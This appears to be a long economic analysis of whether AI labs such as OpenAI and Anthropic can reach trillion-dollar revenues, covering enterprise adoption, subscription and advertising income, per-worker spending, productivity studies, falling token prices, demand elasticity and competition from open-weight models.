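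Anthropic's large accounts are better evidence because they reflect spending. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Anthropic had 500 customers spending more than $1 million a year in February 2026 and more than 1,000 by early April. By the October prospectus, it had nearly 2,000, of whom 250 paid at least $10 million. That number of million-dollar customers doubled in about two months, then took about half a year to nearly double again.

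Even the largest companies still spend little on AI relative to their total expenses. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but Fried reports that these payments were less than 0.1 percent of their expenses in the third quarter. The Fortune 500 takes in around $20 trillion a year. If Anthropic's customers account for half of that and spend nearly all they take in, 0.1 percent of their spending is $10 billion. Raising the share to 1 percent would bring in $100 billion, more than Anthropic's current run rate. To earn a trillion dollars a year from these companies alone, Anthropic would need a tenth of their spending.

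### Coding and the heaviest users

Most people who use AI at work aren't programmers. Six months after the average organization adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11 percent of its weekly users and executives about 9 percent, though many users had no usable job title. Chatterji and colleagues found that more than half of users did some documentation or technical writing in a given week. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm.

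Token use is much less evenly spread, because agents use so many tokens. Through March 2026, ordinary chat produced the vast majority of tokens in ChatGPT Enterprise. By June, OpenAI's agent Codex, which began as a coding tool, was producing 64 percent of the combined total for chat and Codex, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*. Nearly 75 percent of customers' messages to agents were about coding or operating computer systems.

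Coding was also an important source of Anthropic's revenue early in the year. Claude Code had a run rate above $2.5 billion in February, when Anthropic's total was $14 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). Claude Code's share was therefore about 18 percent, which excludes revenue from coding tools that other companies build on Claude.

Heavy use is also concentrated in a minority of firms. OpenAI ranks its enterprise customers by tokens per active user and compares the top 10 percent with the middle 10 percent. The top group used 2.6 times as many tokens per user in January and 8.3 times as many in June. The gap was widest in information and technology, at 11.7 times, and narrowest in manufacturing, at 5.3 times. OpenAI sees a large opportunity for the typical firm to catch up, but the ratio probably overstates how much such a firm could use month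 after month. OpenAI selects the top group again each month, so a company can enter it because of one enormous project and then leave.

Larger American public companies were more likely to have ChatGPT Enterprise, but among the companies that had it, the larger ones used fewer tokens per employee. The median company with it had 2,934 employees, against 424 for the median company without it. Signing a large employer doesn't bring in much usage until its staff find enough work for the model.

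The long-range forecasts depend on other office workers taking up AI as programmers have. Amodei attributes coding's lead mainly to programmers' readiness to try new tools. He told Collison that coding was an early indicator of what would happen everywhere else, on "the same exponential" but moving faster. If he is right, lawyers and accountants mostly need more time to catch up.

OpenAI, like Patel, gives more weight to the nature of the work. A codebase provides clear context, and automated tests can check the result, while much other office work is hard to specify and has no clear test of success. If they are right, other occupations need better models and better access to company information, not just more time.

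Agents appear to be spreading. OpenAI reports that between February and the summer of 2026, the number of weekly Codex users at its enterprise customers grew 108-fold in legal work, 41-fold in sales and in recruiting, and 26-fold in marketing, but only 5-fold in engineering. The comparison is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the starting numbers. If 100 lawyers and 100,000 engineers used Codex in February, the same growth would have added about 10,700 lawyers and 400,000 engineers.

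Some of this newer use is coding by people in other jobs. Designers devoted almost 60 percent of their agent messages to coding. That still earns revenue, but it doesn't show that agents can do the rest of a designer's job. The evidence so far supports strong demand among people who couldn't previously write software for tools that let them do so. It only weakly supports the claim that work in law or sales will use tokens as heavily as programming does.

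### How the pace compares with earlier technologies

AI has reached people faster than the internet did. The internet had about a billion users in 2005, roughly a decade after it opened to the general public, while ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users less than four years after its launch. The comparison favors ChatGPT because early internet users had to buy a computer and wait for a connection, but nearly everyone who tried ChatGPT already had both.

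Cloud computing is a closer comparison for business spending. Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, and its cloud division's annual revenue first reached $80 billion in 2022. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had earned its first dollar less than three years earlier, and its run rate passed $80 billion that October. A run rate is easier to reach than a full year of sales, but that explains only a small part of the difference between 16 years for Amazon and less than four for Anthropic.

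Older technologies spread slowly even after their value was clear. Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, told a Senate committee that American factories began switching to electricity in the 1890s, but electricity overtook steam only around 1920 and the switch was not complete until the 1940s. Factories had arranged their machines around belts driven by one central engine, and the largest gains came only after owners redesigned production.

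Tractors are a better parallel for coding. Farmers in the wheat-growing states adopted them in the 1920s, but tractors took another two decades to become common in corn-growing areas. Rinehart cites the economist Daniel Gross, who found that early tractors suited only a narrow range of jobs and could spread only after manufacturers developed more general machines. The delay therefore wasn't just a matter of corn farmers being slower to accept a good idea. This history fits OpenAI's explanation of coding's lead better than Amodei's, although AI models improve far faster than tractors did.

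### What saturation would look like

Saturation would probably appear first among customers who already use AI heavily. Chatterji and colleagues' method could detect it, because they follow groups of firms from the date each adopted ChatGPT Enterprise. If firms that signed up in 2024 stopped increasing their usage while the total kept growing, all the growth would be coming from new customers, whose supply is limited. For Anthropic, the equivalent sign would be net revenue retention falling from about 900 percent toward 100 percent, the level at which revenue from existing customers stops growing.

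If typical firms caught up with the heaviest AI users even as the heaviest users' consumption kept growing, demand would be spreading. But the gap could also close because the heaviest users had leveled off. They might have run out of profitable work to give the models, and typical firms would then have less room to grow than they now appear to. Weak growth in engineers' use would be especially worrying if lawyers and salespeople were still using few tokens, because no second market would be ready to replace coding.

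The Census Bureau's question about firms' plans gives about six months' warning of changes in how many firms use AI. The share of firms expecting to use AI has consistently been higher than the share already using it. If the two shares met well below 100 percent, most of the remaining firms would have decided that they didn't need AI.

Slower token growth would not by itself show that demand is weakening. Soto and colleagues note that a more capable model may need fewer tokens for the same task, so customers could get more work done without using more tokens. A shortage of computing capacity could also limit usage while demand was still rising. Judging demand therefore requires both spending and token data, but the two currently cover different months. OpenAI's published token figures stop in June 2026, before its revenue flattened in the autumn, so outsiders can't yet tell whether its customers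 stopped increasing their use of AI or bought the additional services from other providers.

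## What consumers and businesses pay, and what they get for it

Most people who use AI pay nothing for it. OpenAI announced on December 2 that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers, a count that includes business seats (Faisal, 2026). That is about one in twelve of its weekly users.

The share of ChatGPT users who pay is rising. It was about 5 percent in July 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* (2025). In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users, together 6.6 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users at the time. The share is now 8.3 percent, already close to the 8.5 percent OpenAI had expected to reach in 2030, although that projection may not have counted business seats.

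In October 2025, Deutsche Bank analysts who looked at payments in five large European countries suggested that OpenAI might be struggling to recruit new subscribers (Fortune, 2025). A few months later, OpenAI said that January and February 2026 were on track to be its best months ever for new subscribers. It had begun selling a cheaper plan worldwide in mid-January, which probably explains part of the recovery.

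### More subscribers at lower prices

That cheaper plan, ChatGPT Go, costs $8 a month in the United States. ChatGPT Plus costs $20, according to *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026). Pro, for the heaviest users, starts at $100, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026).

OpenAI expected Go, its cheap plan with advertising, to attract new users and lead tens of millions of existing subscribers to trade down from Plus, according to an internal forecast described in Muppidi's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year*. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI forecasts $8 ChatGPT Go tier will drive consumer subscribers to 122M* (2026) gives the numbers. The table shows what those subscribers would pay in a year at American list prices, excluding Pro.

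| Plan | Subscribers, end of 2025 | Yearly payments | Forecast subscribers, end of 2026 | Yearly payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ($8) | about 3 million | $0.3 billion | 112 million | $10.8 billion |
| Plus ($20) | about 45 million | $10.8 billion | 9 million | $2.2 billion |
| Total | about 48 million | $11.1 billion | 121 million | $12.9 billion |

In this forecast, the number of subscribers grows 2.5-fold while their total payments grow 16 percent. Actual receipts would be lower because Go costs less in some countries. OpenAI also seems to be falling short of the forecast, since its 100 million subscribers in early December include business seats, which the forecast of 122 million excluded. OpenAI hasn't said how many people have switched to a cheaper plan.

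The same forecast projected 306 million consumer subscribers in 2030. If they chose plans in the same proportions, they would pay about $33 billion a year, roughly 12 percent of the $284 billion in total revenue OpenAI then expected for 2030. Even if all 1.2 billion of today's weekly users bought Plus, they would pay only $288 billion a year.

### Why a large benefit can bring in little revenue

People can get a lot from AI while paying little for it. For *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked American users how much money it would take for them to go without generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98. Multiplied by 82 million users and 12 months, that comes to about $97 billion for 2024. They put the leading sellers' American revenue from generative AI that year at about $7 billion.

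The $98 is the value of having any generative AI at all, but a company can charge only for what its product adds to the free alternatives. Suppose someone values AI at $98 a month and could get $85 of that from a free chatbot. The most they would pay for a better one is $13, so they might buy Go but not Plus. If the free chatbot improved until it was worth $95 to them, they would stop paying, even though they were getting more from AI than before.

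People also tend to ask for more money to give something up than they would spend to get it, so surveys of this kind overstate what customers would pay. Individual customers' valuations also vary widely around the average. A seller that charges everyone $20 loses the people who value the product at $15 and collects only $20 from those who value it at $300. Offering three plans reduces this problem, but as OpenAI's forecast shows, a cheap plan also attracts people who were already paying more.

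Search engines are the extreme case of a service that is worth more to users than they pay for it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Felix Eggers found in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019) that the median American would want $17,530 to give up search engines for a year. Users pay Google nothing for search because it makes its money from advertisers, which OpenAI is now trying to do too.

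### Advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT early in 2026. By March the pilot's annualized revenue had passed $100 million, and by the end of August it had reached $1 billion. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that reaching $1 billion took 200 days, and that only days earlier advertising agencies had complained that the ads weren't performing.

Google took about three years after launching AdWords in 2000 to reach a billion dollars in annual advertising sales, but it had to build its audience during that time. ChatGPT already had 900 million weekly users when it started selling ads. Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, thinks OpenAI hopes to repeat Google's rise but doubts that the two cases are really alike.

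In early December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company's advertising run rate had reached $3 billion. It had been $2 billion before the holidays and jumped after Cyber Monday, November 30, one of the busiest days of the year for online advertising. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that the higher pace may not last. If the figure is that one day's sales multiplied by 365, as its timing suggests, advertisers spent about $8.2 million on Cyber Monday and $5.5 million on an ordinary day in November. The $2 billion rate, about 4 percent of OpenAI's total run rate, is therefore a better guide to annual advertising revenue.

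Revenue per user has a lot of room to grow. Two billion dollars spread over the 1.1 billion weekly users who don't pay is less than $2 each per year. Meta takes in about $250 billion a year, almost all of it from advertising, and about 3.5 billion people use its apps daily, so it earns roughly $70 a year per daily user. At that rate, the 2.6 billion weekly users OpenAI has projected for 2030 would bring in about $180 billion a year.

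That would be an enormous business, but building it would be hard because ChatGPT's users mostly want an answer and don't spend much of their day scrolling past advertisements, as Meta's users do. Advertisers worldwide also spend only a little over $1 trillion a year in total, so most of the revenue in any trillion-dollar forecast has to come from elsewhere.

### What businesses pay per worker

Businesses already provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue, according to Sacra, and hold nearly all of Anthropic's largest accounts. A standard ChatGPT business seat costs $20 a month when billed annually, down from $25 before April. At that price, a trillion dollars a year would require about 4.2 billion seats, more than the number of people in the world with jobs.

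Seats can't account for most of OpenAI's business revenue even now. If a third of its 100 million subscribers were business seats at $20 a month, they would pay about $8 billion a year. Business revenue is half of the company's run rate, or $25 billion. The rest must come from metered usage and from larger contracts that OpenAI negotiates with individual customers.

Employers spend much more on AI for programmers than for other workers. In 2025, Anthropic's documentation gave an expected cost for Claude Code of about $100 to $200 per developer per month, with wide variation. Heavier use of agents has probably raised that since. The table compares several yearly amounts. The figure for large companies assumes that the half of the Fortune 500 that are major Anthropic customers employ about 15 million people. It is an upper limit because these companies' payments were less than 0.1 percent of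 their expenses.

| Yearly amount per worker | |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT business seat | $240 |
| Payments to Anthropic by its Fortune 500 customers | at most about $670 |
| Claude Code for one developer, 2025 | $1,200–2,400 |
| All online software, average company | about $4,800 |
| Median pay of an American software developer, 2024 | about $133,000 |

The software figure comes from a 2025 survey by Zylo, a company that helps firms track their subscriptions, and the pay figure from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Claude Code costs a quarter to a half as much as all the other software the company rents for a developer, but only 1 or 2 percent of the developer's pay, so its price looks much larger to a manager who thinks of it as software than to one who thinks of it as labor.

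The world has perhaps 30 million to 40 million professional developers. To earn a trillion dollars a year from coding alone, AI companies would need to bring in $25,000 to $33,000 per developer, which is more than developers earn in many countries.

The more customers pay, the more evidence they need that the tools are worth the price. A $20 monthly seat pays for itself if it saves an office worker earning $80,000 a year half an hour a month. A $200 monthly subscription pays for itself if it saves an American developer about three hours a month. To justify $33,000 a year, the tools would have to save the equivalent of a quarter of the developer's working time, and the employer would have to get something of value from the time saved.

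### What the time savings are worth

Controlled studies, which Rinehart reviewed for the Senate, usually find that AI speeds up individual tasks. When one company gave an AI assistant to its 5,179 customer support agents in stages, they resolved 14 percent more issues per hour. Beginners improved by about 34 percent, while experts improved little. In field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, developers with a coding assistant completed about 26 percent more tasks. In a trial of 137 law students, published in April 2026, AI raised productivity by 50 to 130 percent on five of six types of legal work.

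These results more than justify a $20 seat. Most come from models that labs have since replaced with far better ones, so gains on the same tasks should be larger today.

Studies showing that AI speeds up work are weaker evidence for large budgets, because faster work doesn't automatically save the employer money. A trial covering 7,137 workers at 66 firms found that people who used an AI tool spent 31 percent less time on email, but their time in meetings didn't change significantly. Their employers still paid the same salaries. A firm gains only if those workers use the free time to produce something else that customers will pay for, or if it needs fewer workers.

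Workers' own estimates can also be badly wrong. In a small experiment in 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. They thought AI had cut their time by 20 percent, but it had added 19 percent. Current models would very likely do better, but the programmers' error is a reason to distrust any renewal based on a staff survey.

Two newer studies measured programmers' output directly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed code changes, did double per developer. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, so there was no sign that the extra code was unusually bad.

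A manager who saw this would renew the contract and probably expand it. But ordering developers to double their pull requests encourages them to split each one in two, which raises the count without producing more software. A doubling of finished features or of revenue per developer would be much stronger evidence for a bigger budget.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but the number of software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not increase to match. This fits Amodei's remark that faster coding removes only one of the obstacles to producing something useful.

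A 30 percent increase in releases is worth a lot, even though sceptics can cite this study. If the extra releases were as valuable as the old ones, they would be worth about $40,000 a year for a developer paid $133,000, many times what Claude Code cost in 2025. The downloads suggest they were worth less. Metered customers also have a problem because their bills grow with coding activity, which rose to as much as 2.8 times its earlier level, while what they can sell grows with releases, which rose to only 1.3 times. These customers have good reason to keep their coding agents and also to ask whether they need to run them so much.

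### Whether the returns show up in profits

McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37 percent. Spending on AI has multiplied over the same period, so most companies have increased their budgets without yet reporting an effect on profit.

That doesn't necessarily mean they are wasting money. A company with yearly costs of $10 billion might spend 0.1 percent of that, or $10 million, on AI. If every dollar returned three, its net gain would be $20 million, or 0.2 percent of its costs. Ordinary changes in wages, prices and sales would easily hide it. The survey also measures what managers believe, so it may miss effects they haven't noticed.

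The excuse gets weaker as AI spending grows. If the same company spent 5 percent of its costs on AI, it would pay $500 million a year, and a threefold return would be a gain of $1 billion. Its finance department would notice whether that gain arrived. If the spending is worthwhile, the share of companies reporting an effect should therefore rise as spending does. If the share stays near 37 percent while AI budgets keep multiplying, many companies will probably cut them.

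Some of Anthropic's customers could cut their spending quickly. Peterson cites reports that many of its large clients have no long-term contract and that two customers each supplied 12 percent of its revenue in 2025. Customers who pay by the token can use less as soon as results disappoint, instead of waiting for the renewal date as they would with a three-year software contract.

### What subscriptions leave for metered usage to supply

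Peterson has worked out how much of OpenAI's required revenue could come from subscriptions and seats. The calculation is a subtraction:

metered revenue needed = total revenue needed − (consumer subscriptions × yearly price) − (business seats × yearly price) − other revenue

He supposes that in ten years OpenAI has 200 million consumer subscriptions, four times as many as it reported in February, and 100 million business seats, about eleven times as many. If two-thirds of the consumers choose Go and the rest choose Plus, they pay an average of $144 each a year, or $28.8 billion altogether. The business seats, at $240 each, add $24 billion, bringing the total to $52.8 billion a year.

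Peterson's lenient case requires OpenAI to earn $347 billion in revenue in year ten, and his reference case requires $1.32 trillion. With other revenue set to zero, metered usage has to make up the difference.

| Consumers' choice of plan | Revenue from subscriptions and seats | Metered revenue needed, lenient case | Metered revenue needed, reference case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Go | $43.2 billion | $304 billion | $1.28 trillion |
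| Two-thirds Go, one-third Plus | $52.8 billion | $295 billion | $1.27 trillion |
| All Plus | $72.0 billion | $275 billion | $1.25 trillion |

The choice of plan hardly matters. The middle row is somewhat generous to OpenAI, which forecast that 92 percent of subscribers would be on Go by the end of 2026. More expensive plans would help a little, adding about $4 billion in revenue if 1 percent of subscribers paid $200 a month for Pro.

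Advertising could make a substantial difference in the lenient case. If OpenAI had 2.6 billion users and earned as much from each as Meta does, its consumer business and its seats would together bring in about $235 billion, or two-thirds of what it needs. An OpenAI that earned most of its money from advertisers and cheap subscriptions would be one of the largest companies in the world. But in the reference case, metered usage would have to supply more than a trillion dollars even with that advertising revenue.

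Anthropic's metered revenue is now running at about $64 billion a year, if usage makes up the same share of sales as it did in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI alone would need nearly five times that amount in the lenient case and 20 times in the reference case. If both labs met their reference requirements and the world has about a billion office workers, metered usage would have to average around $2,700 a year per worker, on top of any seat fee.

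### The customer that the forecasts depend on

A trillion-dollar forecast therefore depends on employers who pay by the token for agents to do work, and who compare the bill with wages. Those customers exist today, mainly in software. Whether there will be enough of them depends on what they get for each additional dollar, but most of the research so far compares workers who have AI with workers who don't. If the first $200 a month brings a large average gain, a firm has good reason to keep paying for AI, but it can't infer from that gain whether to spend $3,000.

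A large company could test directly whether larger AI budgets are worthwhile by randomly assigning its software teams $200, $1,000 or $3,000 per developer per month for a year. It would measure what each team delivered to customers, what that work earned and how many people it took. The highest budget costs $24,000 more per developer per year than the middle one, so it is worthwhile only if those teams produce at least that much more value per developer. The company would have to assign whole teams to each budget, because one developer's extra code can slow down the colleagues who review it.

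If the gains continued up to spending of $3,000 a month per developer, developers could plausibly justify the $25,000 to $33,000 a year each that a trillion dollars from coding would require, at least in countries with high wages. If the gains stopped at around $200 a month, 35 million developers would support roughly $84 billion a year, and the labs would have to earn most of the trillion from other occupations. The same experiment with lawyers, accountants or sales staff would be more useful still, since there is far less evidence about what heavy use of agents is worth to their employers.

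Without such experiments, the best evidence will come from customers who have already spent heavily for a full year. Investors can learn much more from a firm that has seen its results and then commits to a larger budget under a long contract than from one still trying out the tools. Several years of rising commitments would do much to settle the question if the firms' profits or output per worker also rose faster than their competitors'.

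## Falling prices, competition and the share the labs keep

In October 2026, customers who pay by the token were paying about half as much per token as they had earlier in the year. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) cites two price indexes. One, from the research company Silicon Data, fell from $2.07 per million tokens in late May to less than $1. The other, which Ramp calculates from businesses' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, fell 48 percent from a February peak of $1.22.

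Metered revenue is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens sold, so a lab whose price halves has to sell twice as many tokens to earn the same revenue.

### What happens when the price halves

How many more tokens customers buy depends on the price elasticity of demand. For a price change this large, economists often assume that the elasticity is the same at every price. Leaving out its minus sign and calling it ε, the effect on revenue is:

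new revenue ÷ old revenue = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − ε)

Suppose a lab sells 100 billion tokens a month at $2 per million, for revenue of $200,000, and then cuts its price to $1.

| Elasticity | Tokens sold after the cut | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 billion | $141,000 |
| 1 | 200 billion | $200,000 |
| 1.5 | 283 billion | $283,000 |

In the first row, usage rises 41 percent but revenue falls 29 percent. A lab in that position could report record usage every month while its revenue fell.

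OpenAI and Anthropic need their combined revenue to grow about 1.7-fold a year to reach $1 trillion in four years. If prices halved every year and customers bought more only because tokens were cheaper, that growth would require a price elasticity of demand of about 1.8. In practice, customers also buy more because the models improve, so a lower elasticity could be enough.

### When cheaper AI raises total spending

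Optimists often answer worries about falling prices by citing the Jevons paradox. In the 19th century, the British economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase coal consumption, because people would find so many new uses for cheaper power. Applied to AI, the argument is that cheaper tokens will raise total spending, which happens only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1.

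Usage has risen as prices have fallen. But Phillips (2026) points out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that investors need revenue, and that spending growth slowed sharply even as usage surged.

The elasticity of demand for tokens depends partly on what else a task costs. Suppose a firm spends $2 on tokens for each report and $10 on an employee's time to check it, and its demand for reports has an elasticity of 3, which is very high. Halving the token price lowers the cost of a report from $12 to $11, so the firm orders 30 percent more reports and spends 35 percent less on tokens. If nobody had to check the reports, the same price cut would halve their cost, and the firm would order eight times as many and spend four times as much on tokens.

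The Jevons argument is therefore much stronger for work that agents do unsupervised than for work like Novo Nordisk's trial reports, which a person still spends days checking. It also concerns only total spending on AI, which could rise while the frontier labs' revenue fell if most of the new spending went to cheaper competitors.

### Estimates of the elasticity

The most careful estimates come from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses price and usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one interface. It estimates price elasticity using only open-weight models, because several companies host the same model at different prices. Comparing those companies separates the effect of price from that of quality. Each of the 32,539 observations covers one host's sales of one model on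 one day.

A simple comparison across all these models gave an elasticity of 0.55, which is probably too low because better models cost more and also attract more use. Allowing for lasting differences between models raised the estimate to 1.08. The preferred version, which also allows for lasting differences between hosts and for daily changes in each model's popularity, gave 1.11. Its margin of error runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so we can't tell from this estimate whether a host that cuts its price gains or loses revenue.

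Even a precise elasticity of 1.11 would describe demand for one seller's tokens, not demand across the whole market. Suppose ten companies each sell 100 million tokens of the same model a day, and one of them cuts its price by 10 percent. With an elasticity of 1.11, it sells about 12 million more tokens. If 10 million of those come from customers of the other nine, total usage rises by only 2 million tokens, or 0.2 percent. The average price falls by about 1 percent, so the elasticity of the whole market is about 0.2.

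Demirer and colleagues conclude that price cuts are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run. They leave open whether cuts would raise it in the long run, because firms may take a long time to decide how to use cheaper models. Part of the response to prices that they measured came from OpenRouter's software, which can automatically send requests to cheaper hosts.

Their price data help explain why falling prices hurt revenue so little before 2026. A model as capable as GPT-4 became about 1,000 times cheaper in two years, yet the average price OpenRouter's customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025. Customers kept moving to better models, which the labs introduced at about the same prices as the old ones. The newsletter Import AI reports an estimate by economists that America's AI output, adjusted for quality, grew about 24-fold in 2025. They say revenue grew much more slowly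 because the price of any given level of capability fell almost as fast as output rose.

### Prices and spending in 2026

In 2026 the average price fell too. Roytburg (2026) attributes the fall in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* to price cuts by the labs and customers moving to cheaper models. OpenAI reduced the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent, and Anthropic announced cuts in August. By early September, businesses using Ramp were paying OpenAI an average of 48 cents per million tokens and Anthropic 90 cents.

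Monthly data show how much these lower prices offset the growth in usage. Vercel, which runs a gateway through which developers reach many labs' models, published its June figures in *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and its July figures in *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Ramp's October figures come from its lead economist's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), and the November figures come from EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Ramp's token growth is calculated from its price and spending figures.

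| Source and month | Tokens | Average price | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, June | +29% | about flat | +27% |
| Vercel, July | +59% | −13.6% | +37% |
| Ramp, October | about +29% | −21% | +1.65% |
| EconoTimes, November | +79% | −39% | +8% |

These rows don't measure elasticity, because usage also grows for reasons other than price. Dividing the log change in tokens by the log change in price gives about 1.1 for Ramp and 3.2 for Vercel in July, but Vercel's usage grew 29 percent in June without a price cut. If Ramp's customers would have used 10 percent more tokens in October anyway, their elasticity was only about 0.7, and the lower prices reduced what they spent.

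Revenue growth in such a market is hard to forecast because it depends on the small difference between two large changes, the fall in prices and the growth in token use. With prices falling 21 percent a month, spending would more than double in a year if token use grew 35 percent a month, but would shrink by 29 percent if it grew 23 percent a month.

Ramp's spending figures are a poor guide to the labs' total revenue. Its customers spent only 0.5 percent more on Anthropic in October, while Anthropic's run rate rose 14 percent. Much of that growth must have come from customers outside Ramp's sample, such as very large companies or firms abroad. EconoTimes reports a different series, in which spending rose 40 percent in October. In both series, though, falling prices offset most of the latest month's growth in usage.

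OpenAI's July results on Vercel's gateway show how a lab can sell far more tokens without earning much more money. Its share of tokens rose from 10.3 to 12.8 percent while the gateway's total grew 59 percent, so OpenAI's volume nearly doubled. The average cost of its tokens fell to 58 percent of June's level, which implies that their total value rose only about 15 percent. Vercel found that 85 percent of the added volume went to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family. If OpenAI's existing business was unchanged, each added token brought in about 15 percent as much as the average token had in June. This is weak revenue growth but not a loss, since many of those customers would probably not have bought a more expensive model. Vercel values tokens at list prices, so its figures leave out any discounts.

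Price cuts took roughly $600 million from Anthropic's third-quarter growth, through cheaper new model versions and contractual discounts, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The figure overstates the loss if lower prices persuaded customers to use more, because Anthropic counts the revenue from that extra use as usage growth. But it may leave out revenue that Anthropic lost when customers switched to its cheaper models.

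### Caching, routing and agents

Customers can cut their bills without any lab cutting its prices. A more efficient model may need fewer tokens for the same task. A company can also route easy requests to cheap models and keep the expensive ones for hard work. Routing explains the whole fall in Vercel's average price in July. The average would have been about flat if customers had kept June's mix of models. Kharazian told Roytburg that companies were setting defaults that steer employees away from frontier models.

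Caching saves money when a model reads the same text repeatedly, because the lab stores the processed text and charges much less to reuse it. Vercel's *OpenAI models* lists a model released in late October that costs, per million tokens, $2 for new input, $2.50 to store input, $0.10 to reuse it and $10 for output.

The table compares the cost of two hypothetical tasks. In the first, an agent reads the same 100,000 tokens of code at each of 50 steps and writes 1,000 tokens per step. In the second, a chat model reads 500 tokens and writes a 500-token reply.

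| Task | Tokens | Cost | Average price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat reply | 1,000 | $0.006 | $6.00 |
| Agent without caching | 5.05 million | $10.50 | $2.08 |
| Agent with caching | 5.05 million | $1.24 | $0.25 |

Caching cuts the cost of the agent task by 88 percent, but the task still costs about 200 times as much as a chat reply. A customer who replaced 100 chat replies with one agent task would pay about twice as much, even though the average price per token would fall by 96 percent.

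Token price indexes can therefore fall sharply because customers are buying more valuable work. Chris Clark, a co-founder of OpenRouter, told Phillips that cached tokens from long agent tasks were one reason for the fall in prices. Agents already accounted for 59 percent of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in the spring, twice their share six months earlier. Some of the alarm about prices is therefore misplaced, but the shift to agent work doesn't explain Luna's 80 percent cut or Anthropic's $600 million.

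Friar would like OpenAI's large customers to pay for completed work instead of tokens. OpenAI would then keep the savings from caching and more efficient models, at least until a competitor offered the same work for less.

### How far customers switch to open-weight models

Open-weight models are the cheapest alternative to the leading labs' models. In December 2025 they cost almost 90 percent less than closed models with the same benchmark scores, but supplied only a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may not capture differences in ability, or that customers may worry about privacy, support or an unfamiliar brand.

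The quality gap between open-weight and frontier models seems to have narrowed in 2026. Two open-weight models released that summer, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, can handle long agent tasks, and GLM 5.2 costs about a fifth as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The two are also the first open-weight models to take a noticeable share of spending on Vercel's gateway, where customers pay more than 11 times as much per token for them as for DeepSeek's models. So as open-weight models approach the frontier, their sellers can charge more, which eases some of the pressure on prices but takes customers from the labs.

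Estimates of how much switching has happened depend on what is counted. The table adds figures from Tunguz (2026), an investor who tracks OpenRouter, and from Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

| What is counted | Date | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter tokens (Demirer and colleagues) | December 2025 | 25% |
| OpenRouter tokens from named models (Tunguz) | Summer 2026 | 69% |
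| Vercel tokens (Vercel) | July 2026 | 36% |
| Vercel tokens (Constellation Research) | August 22, 2026 | 62% |
| Vercel spending at list prices (Vercel) | July 2026 | 8.6% |
| Businesses on Ramp using open-weight or Chinese models (Roytburg) | September 2026 | 3.6% |

OpenRouter and Vercel attract developers who want to switch between models easily, so their customers switch more than most. Ramp's figure is closer to ordinary business behavior, but it may miss companies that use an open-weight model inside another firm's product. The 8.6 percent matters most for revenue. If customers had bought the same open-weight tokens at the average price of all other models, total spending on the gateway would have been 43 percent higher. That increase is an upper limit on what the labs lost, because many customers would not have bought those tokens at that price.

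Developers change models readily. Three in five of the larger teams on Vercel's AI Gateway moved at least a quarter of their usage to different models between June and July. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that customers with heavy workloads use more than 30 models on average and show no loyalty to particular open-weight labs.

More established companies have been slower. In the Microsoft data that Demirer and colleagues studied, about half of firms used a single model in mid-2025, and most of the others put more than 90 percent of their usage through one. But little prevents them from leaving. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

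### Why some customers keep paying for the best model

In July, Anthropic received 65 percent of spending on Vercel's gateway while handling 30 percent of the tokens. Its tokens cost an average of 4.4 times as much as other providers', up from 3.4 times in June. In coding, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens, while Anthropic received more than 80 percent of the spending. Vercel concludes that price competition occurs mostly in the part of the market with the least spending.

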